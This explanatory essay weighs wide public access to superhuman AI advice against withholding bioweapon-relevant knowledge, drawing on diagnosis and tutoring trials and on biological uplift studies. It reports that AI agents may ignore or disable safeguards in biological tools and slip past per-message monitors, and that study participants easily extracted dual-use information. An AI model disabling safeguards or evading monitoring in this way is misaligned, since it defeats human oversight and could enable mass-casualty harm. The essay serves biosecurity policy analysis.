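# Widening access to superintelligent AI advice while withholding dangerous biological knowledge

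## Two aims that conflict: wide access and withheld knowledge

People now ask AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude about illness, law and science, and often get answers as good as an expert's. The same systems have learned a lot of biology, including some of what a person would need to know to make a biological weapon. A group of policies is meant to give most people the full benefit of the advice while keeping a small body of dangerous knowledge from anyone who might misuse it. Some apply to the AI system, others to its users, and others to the laboratory materials needed to turn knowledge into a weapon.

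AI advice is superintelligent in a given field when it is better than that of the best human experts in that field. Published comparisons mostly set AI against a sample of experts, which is a slightly easier test than beating the best of them, but the margins are wide. In a study by Microsoft, the company's own system diagnosed very hard simulated medical cases more accurately than physicians did. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Vaccine laboratories need this skill, but an attacker would need it too.

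The wording of the goal comes from MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on how society should prepare for very rapid AI-driven progress. They write that access to superintelligent assistance could end up with the leaders of a few AI companies, with influential people in one country, or with almost everybody. If only a small group has it, that group may become difficult to hold to account, and power may become extremely centralised. They therefore want to steer development towards wide access, "while preventing access to particular dangerous knowledge like the ability to design bioweapons". They mention this exception only in a parenthesis, but it is hard to carry out.

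### Why one aim gets in the way of the other

Biology is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge, and often the same request, serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A general-purpose model learns biology from an enormous body of text in which hazardous knowledge isn't clearly separated from the rest. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, describes why this makes hazardous knowledge hard to remove. The knowledge of biological sequences and pathogens that lets a model help with vaccines could also help someone modify a dangerous pathogen. Removing it broadly therefore removes useful science too, while removing only a narrow part may fail because a model can sometimes infer what is missing from the harmless material that remains.

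A researcher and an attacker may use identical words to ask why an experiment keeps failing. Any rule that looks only at the words will therefore let some harmful requests through and block some harmless ones, a mistake called a false positive. A developer can make either kind of mistake rarer by tolerating more of the other, but reducing both requires more information, such as who is asking.

The number of false positives worth tolerating depends on uplift, the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system beyond what the internet and other existing sources provide. If uplift is close to zero, restrictions inconvenience scientists while protecting almost nobody. If it is large, even very rare misuse could do enough harm to justify considerable inconvenience, because an epidemic spreads beyond its first victims. Bengio and colleagues found mixed evidence on how large uplift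 is. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful uplift.

Wide access and withheld knowledge conflict mainly in microbiology and its neighbouring fields. A tenant who wants help with a lease doesn't need the restricted material, and a patient asking about a diagnosis seldom does. The people who lose most from a badly designed restriction include those working on treatments and vaccines.

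### Knowledge, advice and action

"Withholding dangerous knowledge" covers three different jobs, because an AI system can supply facts, advice or action.

A developer that tries to keep a widely published fact out of a model's training data achieves little, because people can still find the fact in textbooks and libraries. The case for withholding is stronger when a fact is obscure, or when a model would bring together scattered facts for someone who could not have found them alone.

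Advice fits facts to one person's problem and corrects that person's errors. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, explains that a chatbot, unlike a web search, can combine many sources, pitch the result at a beginner's level, and raise considerations that the user did not know to ask about. His example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons and failed. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology and the relevant protocols for one important step, but could not get it to work. Sandbrink thinks that tailored instructions and troubleshooting might have changed the outcome, though he grants that the cult also failed for other reasons.

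It is unclear how far advice can replace laboratory experience. Much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down, and Sandbrink expected AI to make some kinds of it accessible sooner than others. An AI adviser could share undocumented changes to a protocol and the combined understanding that normally takes a team of specialists, but it could do little to teach the muscle memory of handling a pipette. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had reported that AI systems already supplied some kinds of tacit knowledge and that some systems offered troubleshooting over live video and audio.

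Harmful advice is harder to block than specific facts, because an answer may be dangerous in how it fits the user's situation even when every statement in it has already been published. Designers of safeguards therefore have to consider the whole conversation and, if possible, who the user is.

An AI agent is a model that does the work itself. It can plan, use software tools and carry out a long series of steps with little supervision. In *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested agents on practical work rather than factual recall, and compared them with PhD biologists who had at least a year of experience in molecular biology and two years in coding. The leading models consistently matched or beat the biologists on well-documented technical procedures. Results were mixed on tasks that required biological creativity, and no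 model could automate the whole process. The comparison covered only discrete tasks, so it is better evidence about the difficulty of particular steps than about anyone's chance of completing all of them.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), warning signs from agents, unlike those from chatbots, may be spread across the tools an agent calls, the code it runs and the data it opens, so a monitor that reads one question and one answer at a time would miss them. The Forum also doubts that safeguards built into individual biological tools will be enough, because agents may ignore or disable them. For higher-risk work it suggests extra authorisation, logging and human review, which limit what an agent may do regardless of what it knows.

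### Chatbots and biological design tools

Chatbots use large language models, which developers train mainly on text. A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biological molecules. Sandbrink, who introduced that term, argued that language models make existing capabilities available to more people, while design tools mainly help people who are already skilled and raise the "ceiling of harm", the worst outcome that a capable group could bring about. If the two technologies converge, the ceiling rises and more people can reach it.

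Safeguards for chatbots do not transfer easily to biological design tools. A chatbot can refuse a request, and a second system can check what it writes, but a design tool produces a structure or a sequence, and specialists have trouble saying which outputs count as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in 2025 that, for this reason, refusal training and automatic monitoring were common for language models but existed only in theory for biological tools. A survey cited by Bengio and colleagues found that only 3% of 375 such tools had any safeguards. Many of these tools pose little risk, so the figure somewhat overstates the gap, but it shows how much of the protective work to date has gone into chatbots.

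In 2023, Sandbrink called the risks he described largely speculative and expected the boundary between language models and biological design tools to weaken. That boundary has since weakened. The Frontier Model Forum reports that language-model agents can now choose and operate biological tools to some degree, so users no longer need much of the expertise those tools used to require. Agents may also become able to approximate a restricted tool using published papers and open software. Restricting a hazardous tool could then become less effective even if nobody steals it.

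### Where the ideas come from

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He separated data hazards, where the danger lies in specific details such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, from idea hazards, where a general idea is enough for someone with the right preparation. He added attention hazards, which arise when someone points out an especially potent possibility among things already public, saving an adversary a long search through the many ways of doing harm. Attention hazards are especially relevant to AI advice, since a large part of a good adviser's work is sorting through public material and picking out what matters. They also answer, at least in part, the common objection that a model only repeats what is already on the internet.

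Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, because information does so much more good than harm. Clumsy suppression can draw attention to what it is meant to hide, and policies that restrict information have often served special interests. He left open whether society should decide more deliberately which fields of knowledge to promote or impede, or commit to free inquiry and accept the resulting harms.

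*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) offers a way around part of this dilemma. Under structured access, the developer keeps the AI model's file on its own servers, so people can use the model without being able to copy or inspect the file. The developer can set rules about who uses the model and for what, and can prevent users from altering or rebuilding it to escape those rules. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, gives up both kinds of control and cannot take the model back later. Shevlane thinks selective disclosure does not help much, because no amount of "how-to" information is enough for the good applications but too little for the bad ones.

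Structured access keeps the model on the developer's servers, but users still receive its answers, and an answer that explains how to do something is itself "how-to" information. This limit matters a great deal for biology, and it means that the lack of a sweet spot Shevlane described recurs in each conversation. Developers have still adopted structured access widely. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes services that offer fairly open use of biological tools while keeping the weights and data hidden. In *Five Things*, the newsletter writer mattsbiodefense (2026) noted that OpenAI had opened its GPT-Rosalind science model to only a few selected partners.

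One objection to structured access is that it puts the developer in charge. Shevlane accepts that it does unless governments or independent bodies set the terms. He doubts, however, that releasing the technology would spread power as people assume, because someone who downloads a model can use it freely but gains no say over how others use it. Sandbrink, who also favours weighing restrictions, worries that giving certain groups exclusive access to AI capabilities could entrench social inequality. A similar concern led MacAskill and Moorhouse to argue for wide access.

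Much of the argument about "democratising AI" conflates different aims. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, found that people use the phrase to mean letting more of the public use AI, take part in developing it, share in its profits, or have a say in how society governs it. The first three widen access of some kind, but the fourth can narrow it, because the public may vote for restrictions, as democracies do with some medicines. Seger and colleagues give governance priority because they think access is only worth having if it matches what the people affected want. They also point out that people can benefit from a tool without having access to it. For example, a few licensed researchers could run a hazardous drug-discovery system, and everyone could still have the drugs.

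That example works less well for advice, because most of the value of advice is in the conversation itself, and a licensed biologist cannot ask every stranger's question for them. The goal of wider access is also often unclear. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 75% of the research papers it examined that invoke democratisation state no goal for it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) develops the governance meaning of the term and proposes a scale for judging how democratic an AI organisation's decisions are. For biological restrictions, the practical questions are who decides what to withhold and whether anyone outside the company can challenge that decision.

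### Five places to apply control

No single safeguard covers every route to harm. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favoured layered defences across both the AI systems and the biological supply chain. The Frontier Model Forum explains that imperfect barriers protect well in combination if they fail independently. There are five places to put these safeguards.

- In training, a developer can filter hazardous material out of the data or teach the model to decline certain requests.
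- At the request, the developer can use a classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests and answers and flags those in a restricted category, and can then refuse a flagged request or hand it to a less capable model, which is known as a fallback.
- With the user, it can offer trusted access, a scheme that lifts some restrictions for people or institutions once someone has checked their identity and purpose.
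- In the record of use, reviewers can look for patterns across many conversations that no single request would reveal.
- At the physical materials, sellers of made-to-order DNA can carry out synthesis screening, which means checking what a customer orders and who the customer is before anything ships.

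## What wider access gives people, and how it is widened

There are two main reasons to want wide access. Good advice helps the person who gets it, and advice that only a few people can get gives them an advantage over everyone else. The evidence for the first reason is strongest in medicine and education, where researchers have compared AI with professionals or run randomised trials. The second reason rests mostly on arguments about what more capable systems would make possible.

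### How good the advice is: medical diagnosis

In October 2026 the journal *Science* published Microsoft's test of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that the company presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). MAI-DxO uses language models to simulate a panel of doctors and compares their diagnoses before choosing one. In the test, which imitated a consultation, the AI system or the physician asked questions, ordered medical tests and revised the diagnosis as results came in, while the researchers tracked the estimated cost of the tests ordered.

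The harder set was 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of them. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On a second set, of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%.

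The second comparison is the better guide to ordinary medicine because journals tend to publish unusual cases. The physicians also worked alone, whereas hospitals normally refer very hard cases to specialists or a team. All the cases were simulated, so the scores don't measure whether patients would have recovered sooner. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will talk to the system while physicians assess them separately.

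Some evidence from real patients already exists. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes an earlier study in *Science*, in which researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel tested an OpenAI reasoning model. The model matched and often outperformed doctors at diagnosis and decisions about care. One experiment used the records of emergency department patients. In one of these cases, the model correctly suggested, based on the patient's history, that lupus, an autoimmune disease, had inflamed the heart. But hospital staff had written those records. A patient at home has to decide which symptoms to mention, and neither study tested how well people do that.

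*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of Microsoft's work, suggests that the public can get most of this ability. OpenAI's o3, a model then on general sale, diagnosed 78.6% of the hard cases without MAI-DxO, at an estimated cost of $7,850 in tests. With MAI-DxO, it diagnosed 79.9% for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. Microsoft's system therefore saved a lot of money on tests and added some accuracy, but the general-purpose model was already far more accurate than the physicians. For someone who lives hours from a specialist or cannot afford one, access to such a model could matter more than the comparison with a hospital team implies.

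### What people do with access: three trials of AI tutors

The diagnosis studies measured how good the advice was when researchers ran the system. Three trials of AI tutors, with results published in 2026, measured what happened when ordinary students got access, and their results varied widely. Each reports its effect in standard deviations, which measure how spread out students' scores are. A gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation moves a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 60th percentile.

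The best result came from Sierra Leone. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools. The researchers randomly chose half of the mathematics classrooms in each school and grade to use Google's Gemini in half of their lessons for eight weeks. Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in those classrooms than in the others, though the uncertainty is wide (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). The researchers equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. Google makes the product and ran the trial, but it hired an outside firm to write and administer the tests.

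Teachers set the goals of each lesson, wrote the opening prompts, put students in pairs at a shared device, and led a class discussion afterwards. About 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had asked for. The researchers had expected far lower take-up, because voluntary use of new educational tools often stays around 5%.

In Tennessee, students had just as much opportunity to use a tutor but mostly ignored it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 middle schools. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind had compulsory daily sessions practising mathematics on the Khan Academy website, with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, beside each problem. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what the website seems to achieve without AI.

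Although 96% of students tried the tutor at least once, the typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Most messages were one- or two-word answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the obstacle is engagement rather than access, but their data cannot rule out that the tutor helped the few students who used it seriously.

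Access to an AI tutor appears to have harmed students at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues followed 2,379 undergraduates taught by 30 instructors. Half of the instructors, chosen at random, added the tutor to their course. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the tutor. Students in those sections also participated much less in online coursework such as quizzes and discussions. The estimated loss in grades was more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend university.

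This result is hard to interpret. Palmer (2026) reports in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers* that only about 15% of the students who had the tutor used it. If they accounted for the whole effect, their grades would have to have fallen by about two and a half standard deviations on average, which is implausible. Perhaps instructors changed how they taught once a tutor was available, or students who never opened it relied on knowing they could. The result could also be due to chance, since only 30 instructors were randomised and the estimate for all courses combined, 0.29, was marginally significant. The university had considered offering the tool to all 40,000 students but is now holding off.

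A larger trial, with 7,200 students, found that AI tutors can improve learning at university, which contradicts the idea that they generally harm students. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, asked instructors to design AI tools for their own courses and randomly decided which classes would get them first. Scores in supervised exams, where students could not use AI, rose by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations. The instructors had volunteered and had regular technical support, so a university that simply buys the software should expect less.

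The quality of AI tutoring does not seem to be the main problem. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and the AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains. But a tool's design can affect how much students learn. Oreopoulos and Low cite an experiment in which high school students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 solved more practice problems but did worse on later exams taken without it, while a version that gave only hints avoided the harm. Greater use doesn't guarantee a benefit either. In *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026), in-person tutors increased young children's use of an AI reading programme, but Oreopoulos and Low report that the children's reading did not improve.

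Schoolwork is a demanding test of whether access to AI helps people, because a student who lets the AI do the work learns nothing, whereas a patient who gets a correct diagnosis benefits without learning any medicine. Some of what holds for schoolwork probably applies to advice in general. A person has to notice that they need help, describe the problem and act on the answer, and people who already have advantages may do this better. In Sierra Leone, the students who began with stronger mathematics gained the most, and Google and Fab AI note that new educational tools often widen gaps in this way.

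### The argument from power

Even if many people make little use of AI advice, one reason not to let a small group keep it to themselves is that advice often helps one person at another's expense. A landlord with a far better adviser than the tenant will write a lease that favours the landlord. Better advice gives companies the same advantage over their suppliers, and governments over their critics. If the advice were much better than anything the other side could obtain, that side might not even see what it was losing.

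Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, puts wide access near the centre of his plan in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wants developers first to solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to reliably do what people want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He would give users a lot of freedom within broad limits set by society. OpenAI sells the access he recommends, which is a reason to look for support elsewhere.

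The most detailed version is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems could do their work, that check would disappear. One danger the researchers describe is exclusive access. The leaders of an AI project, or officials who control it, could set huge numbers of copies of the best system to work on strategy, persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons before anyone else had anything comparable. The researchers therefore want several independent groups to have access to powerful capabilities, so that they can check one another.

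*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, places the same worry in a wider context, in which AI might compress decades of scientific and political change into a few years and institutions would need good advice to keep up. That essay and *AI-Enabled Coups* both come from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, so they are closer to one line of thought than to two independent findings. The argument is also a forecast, since nobody has yet used better AI advice to seize power. The danger depends on how large one group's lead becomes and how long it lasts.

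Wide access may also do less to equalise people than its supporters hope. Even if everyone can use the same model, a large company can pay for a thousand copies to work on a lawsuit for a week, while the person it is suing asks a few questions on a free account. That person is still much better off than someone with no adviser. Wide access protects people by giving them a decent minimum of advice, and it gives journalists, courts and opposition parties some means of checking what the powerful do.

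This argument counts little against withholding only dangerous biology, because nobody needs that knowledge to investigate a ministry or run for office. It has much more force when a developer responds to a biological risk by keeping a whole model from the public, because people then lose its legal, financial and political advice as well.

Holding back a release also widens the gap between the models that companies use internally and those that outsiders can examine. The company can keep using the unreleased model, including to build the next one, while regulators, academics and voters judge AI by an older version. Outsiders miss little in a six-month delay if models are improving slowly, but if AI is speeding up AI research, the delay could leave them with a badly outdated idea of what the company can do. A developer can reduce this problem by letting outside evaluators test the unreleased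 model, although that doesn't help the people who would have used it.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, uses both kinds of restriction. It has released its Claude Fable models widely but blocks their use for professional biology and drug development because of the dual-use risks. For its Mythos-class models, it is setting up a trusted-access programme for life scientists with the US government and has enrolled the first participants. If the concern is how power is distributed, blocking one subject is easier to justify than restricting an entire model.

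### How access gets wider

Falling prices have widened access more than anything else so far. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* tracked what developers paid to use a model at the level of GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT. That price fell by more than 99%, from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments by which companies measure use) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. Altman expects the cost of intelligence to approach the cost of the electricity that produces it.

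These savings apply to a fixed level of ability. The newest models usually cost much more than older ones, so someone with little money can cheaply get advice from last year's models while others pay for this year's. The older models are good enough for many purposes. The Tennessee tutoring programme cost about $15 per student per year, whereas intensive human tutoring often costs several thousand dollars. Software as cheap as the Tennessee programme can be good value even if its effect is small.

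Free accounts widen access further by removing the need to pay. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, free users could use it up to a limit, after which a smaller model took over. This common arrangement gives most people a little use of the best system and then a weaker one, which suits an occasional question about a rash better than a long legal dispute. It also leaves the company knowing very little about most of the people it serves, so safeguards for free users can't rely much on knowing who they are.

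Some companies subsidise access for particular groups. In 2026 Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists a year of access to Claude. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, with five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. The head of a laboratory at a university or nonprofit institution has to apply, and can then add colleagues. Each laboratory can have one plan of up to 25 seats, so 400 laboratories with full plans could use up the first offer, though Anthropic intends to extend it. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project.

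Biologists and chemists can get free seats under the scheme, but for now they can use only Anthropic's Opus-class models. Physicists on the same plan don't face this limit. The company is thus withholding its more capable systems from the research where dual-use knowledge matters most. The scheme also excludes scientists at companies and anyone working without an institution, some of whom may need the discount more than a well-funded laboratory does.

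Governments can buy or negotiate access for a whole population. In February 2025, Estonia announced AI Leap, a national programme that planned to give 20,000 upper secondary students and 3,000 teachers access to AI learning tools from that September, and to add 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers a year later. The programme includes training for teachers, which may matter as much as the software, judging by the tutor trials. A national buyer can also ask for things a single school cannot, such as protection for students' data or a version of the tool that coaches instead of answering. The risk is dependence on a foreign supplier that may later raise its price or change the product.

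Nationwide commercial offers carry a similar risk. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving users in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, one of its cheaper subscriptions. Such an offer can reach far more people than a school programme, but it ends when the company chooses, and it comes without teachers or others to help people use it well.

A country can avoid some of this dependence by building a model with public money. In September 2025, the Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a model trained on text in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English. Apertus is an open-weight model, so nobody can withdraw it from a country that relies on it. But publicly funded teams have much less computing power than the largest companies, and their models are less capable. These models guarantee a basic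 level of access but don't narrow the gap between people who can use the most capable models and people who can't.

An AI adviser is useful to someone who doesn't speak English only if it works in a language they know, and whether it can speak may matter as much as how many languages it covers. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor that an Arizona school district offered to 6,000 students. It can speak Spanish and six other languages, using a cartoon version of the student's own teacher. Half of the students solved at least two problems a week with it, including students still learning English, who are often hard to reach. These students scored higher in mathematics, but they weren't randomly assigned to use it and may have been more motivated. Google and Fab AI suspect that weak reading and unfamiliarity with computers kept some students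 in Sierra Leone from gaining more.

### Who is still left out

The largest excluded group has no internet connection. The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline in 2025. Lower AI prices do not help them directly. Many others have a phone but share it, pay for data by the megabyte, or lack a bank card. Anthropic's free seats for scientists require a valid payment method, which excludes some researchers in poor countries whom a free offer would help most.

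Other people have the money and the connection but live where the services aren't offered. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and scientists who use Anthropic's plan must be in a country where it is available. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its restrictions to companies majority-owned by people or firms in unsupported countries, such as China, wherever those companies operate. It gave legal and security reasons, including that a government could compel such a company to share data or help its military.

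Regional blocks are a crude way to keep dangerous biological knowledge from people who would misuse it. They may still make sense for slowing a rival state, and sanctions may leave a company no choice. A block denies a paediatrician in Tehran help with every diagnosis, including the many that have nothing to do with pathogens, but does not stop a would-be attacker in a supported country from opening an account. Blocks also push whole populations towards domestic models and models that anyone can download, whose safeguards the blocking company does not control.

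## How much AI adds to the ability to cause biological harm

Researchers have tried to measure how much AI helps people cause biological harm by testing AI models on questions about laboratory problems, by comparing plans that people wrote with and without a model's help, and by watching novices attempt the work in a laboratory. AI looks most impressive on the questions and least so in the laboratory, but the laboratory evidence covers only models from mid-2025 or earlier.

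### Tests of knowledge

The best-known question-based test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, introduced in 2025. Each question describes a practical problem in a virology laboratory, often with an image, and lists several statements about it. A person or model scores only by picking out every true statement and no false ones. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%. This is low partly because the marking is strict, and someone who judges five statements correctly and one wrongly gets nothing. But the virologists also had the advantage of answering questions within their own speciality, as Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out.

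Models passed this baseline in 2025, when o3 beat almost all of the virologists. In June 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 56% for Claude Mythos 5 in the model's system card, the document in which a developer publishes a new model's test results. In September it reported 58% for Mythos 5.1 on a slightly updated version of the test. The VCT now does little to distinguish between leading models.

A high VCT score is limited evidence of danger. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. The test's questions are also already written in an expert's vocabulary, with the possible answers listed, whereas a novice who is stuck in a laboratory has to work out what to ask.

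*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps novices with computer-based biology tasks. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biology experiments, and their tasks came from eight tests, including the VCT. Some participants could use several leading models from mid-2025, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The largest gain on any single test was about fourfold, so the overall figure probably comes from a statistical model rather than a simple ratio of scores.

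On four of the tests, the researchers could compare the novices with experts who had used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI did better on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have favoured the novices. Only ten people, none with a science background, did the question tests, alternating between having AI and not having it. The other 47 typically did one long programming task each. Some participants already had experience of evaluating language models, and everyone knew whether they were in the group with AI.

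Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not making full use of the models' ability. Safeguards were not the main obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information from the models of the time.

### Written plans

Quizzes don't cover many of the decisions someone preparing an attack has to make, so several groups of researchers have asked people to write whole plans. In an early and influential 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute, teams of three spent up to seven weeks planning a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a chatbot. Specialists scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in how workable they were. The chatbots were 2023 models with their safeguards in place, and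 the study had so few teams that it could have missed a moderate effect.

OpenAI published a similar result that year from a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant.

Anthropic got a different result with its Claude 4 models in 2025. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Anthropic, those with Claude scored much higher, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. The newer models were more capable than those RAND had tested, and refusals no longer hindered participants. We can't tell from the trials how much each of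 these changes contributed.

These trials were small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that the groups had 8 to 10 people and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. It lists no such trial for the six other companies it covered, and it leaves out OpenAI's earlier study. A plan that a grader rates highly can also fail in practice. Anthropic calls its trials imperfect proxies because they leave out tacit knowledge, access to materials and the attacker's persistence.

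### Novices in a real laboratory

In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company found no evidence that Claude helped, but both groups did surprisingly well, which left little room for Claude to improve their results.

The nonprofit Active Site ran a far larger trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers were off. Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science.

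Over eight weeks the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they produced was harmless. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

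The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference on this measure.

Almost everyone failed, so the trial was too small to rule out a meaningful effect on that measure. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rates they saw, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

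Other measures favoured the AI group. In the task of growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step.

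In a pooled analysis of all five tasks, designed after the results were in, AI made success at a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). AI may therefore have given no benefit or even reduced the chance of success, but a very large benefit is unlikely for these models and users.

The work was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one process. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask another person for help or study between sessions, and they had to stop after eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, was one of the two funders. It was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

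### Why high scores and weak laboratory results can both be true

The models in Active Site's trial belonged to the same generation that had outscored expert virologists on the VCT. The usual explanation for the gap between those scores and the trial's results is that lab work requires hands-on skill. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to copy from a video than from a description.

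Hands-on skill cannot explain all of the results, though. Growing cells requires sterile technique and a practised eye, yet far more people managed it than the researchers had expected, even without AI. Participants had much more trouble with a task closer to desk work, which involved analysing genetic sequences and choosing suitable materials. The models often gave them wrong answers on that task.

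SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that models from 2026 advise more accurately. Bad advice is a less lasting obstacle than novices' lack of manual skill, because each new model can give better advice. Active Site's result is therefore a poor guide to what novices could do with current models, although nobody has measured how much the better advice would help them.

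Other researchers think that tacit knowledge was never as strong a barrier as people assumed. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, write that the simplest forms of biological misuse would need only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on inexperience as a safeguard. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can master difficult practical work, but it involved explosives, not living organisms. The low completion rate in Active Site's trial is evidence that tacit knowledge is a substantial barrier, at least for people who have only eight weeks.

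How people used the models also mattered. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, though much of their work depended on how things looked. Yet heavier users were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong or incomplete answer, or know which question to ask next. An expert can do both, and the VCT does not test either skill.

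If poor use of the models was part of the problem, the gap could narrow even if the models' knowledge doesn't improve. People are getting used to working with AI, and agents need less guidance than the chatbots of 2025. An agent can, for example, analyze a sequence for its user, though it still can't do the physical lab work.

### Predicting whether a viral shell will assemble

The studies with novices mainly test the use of existing knowledge, but in June 2026 Anthropic reported a test closer to design. Gene therapies often use a harmless virus to deliver DNA into a patient's cells. Engineers alter the virus's outer shell to make it work better, but some alterations prevent the shell from assembling. Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied 1,000 sequences for altered shells that it had never published, so no model could have seen the answers in training. The models estimated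 how likely each shell was to assemble, and Dyno scored the estimates against experimental results.

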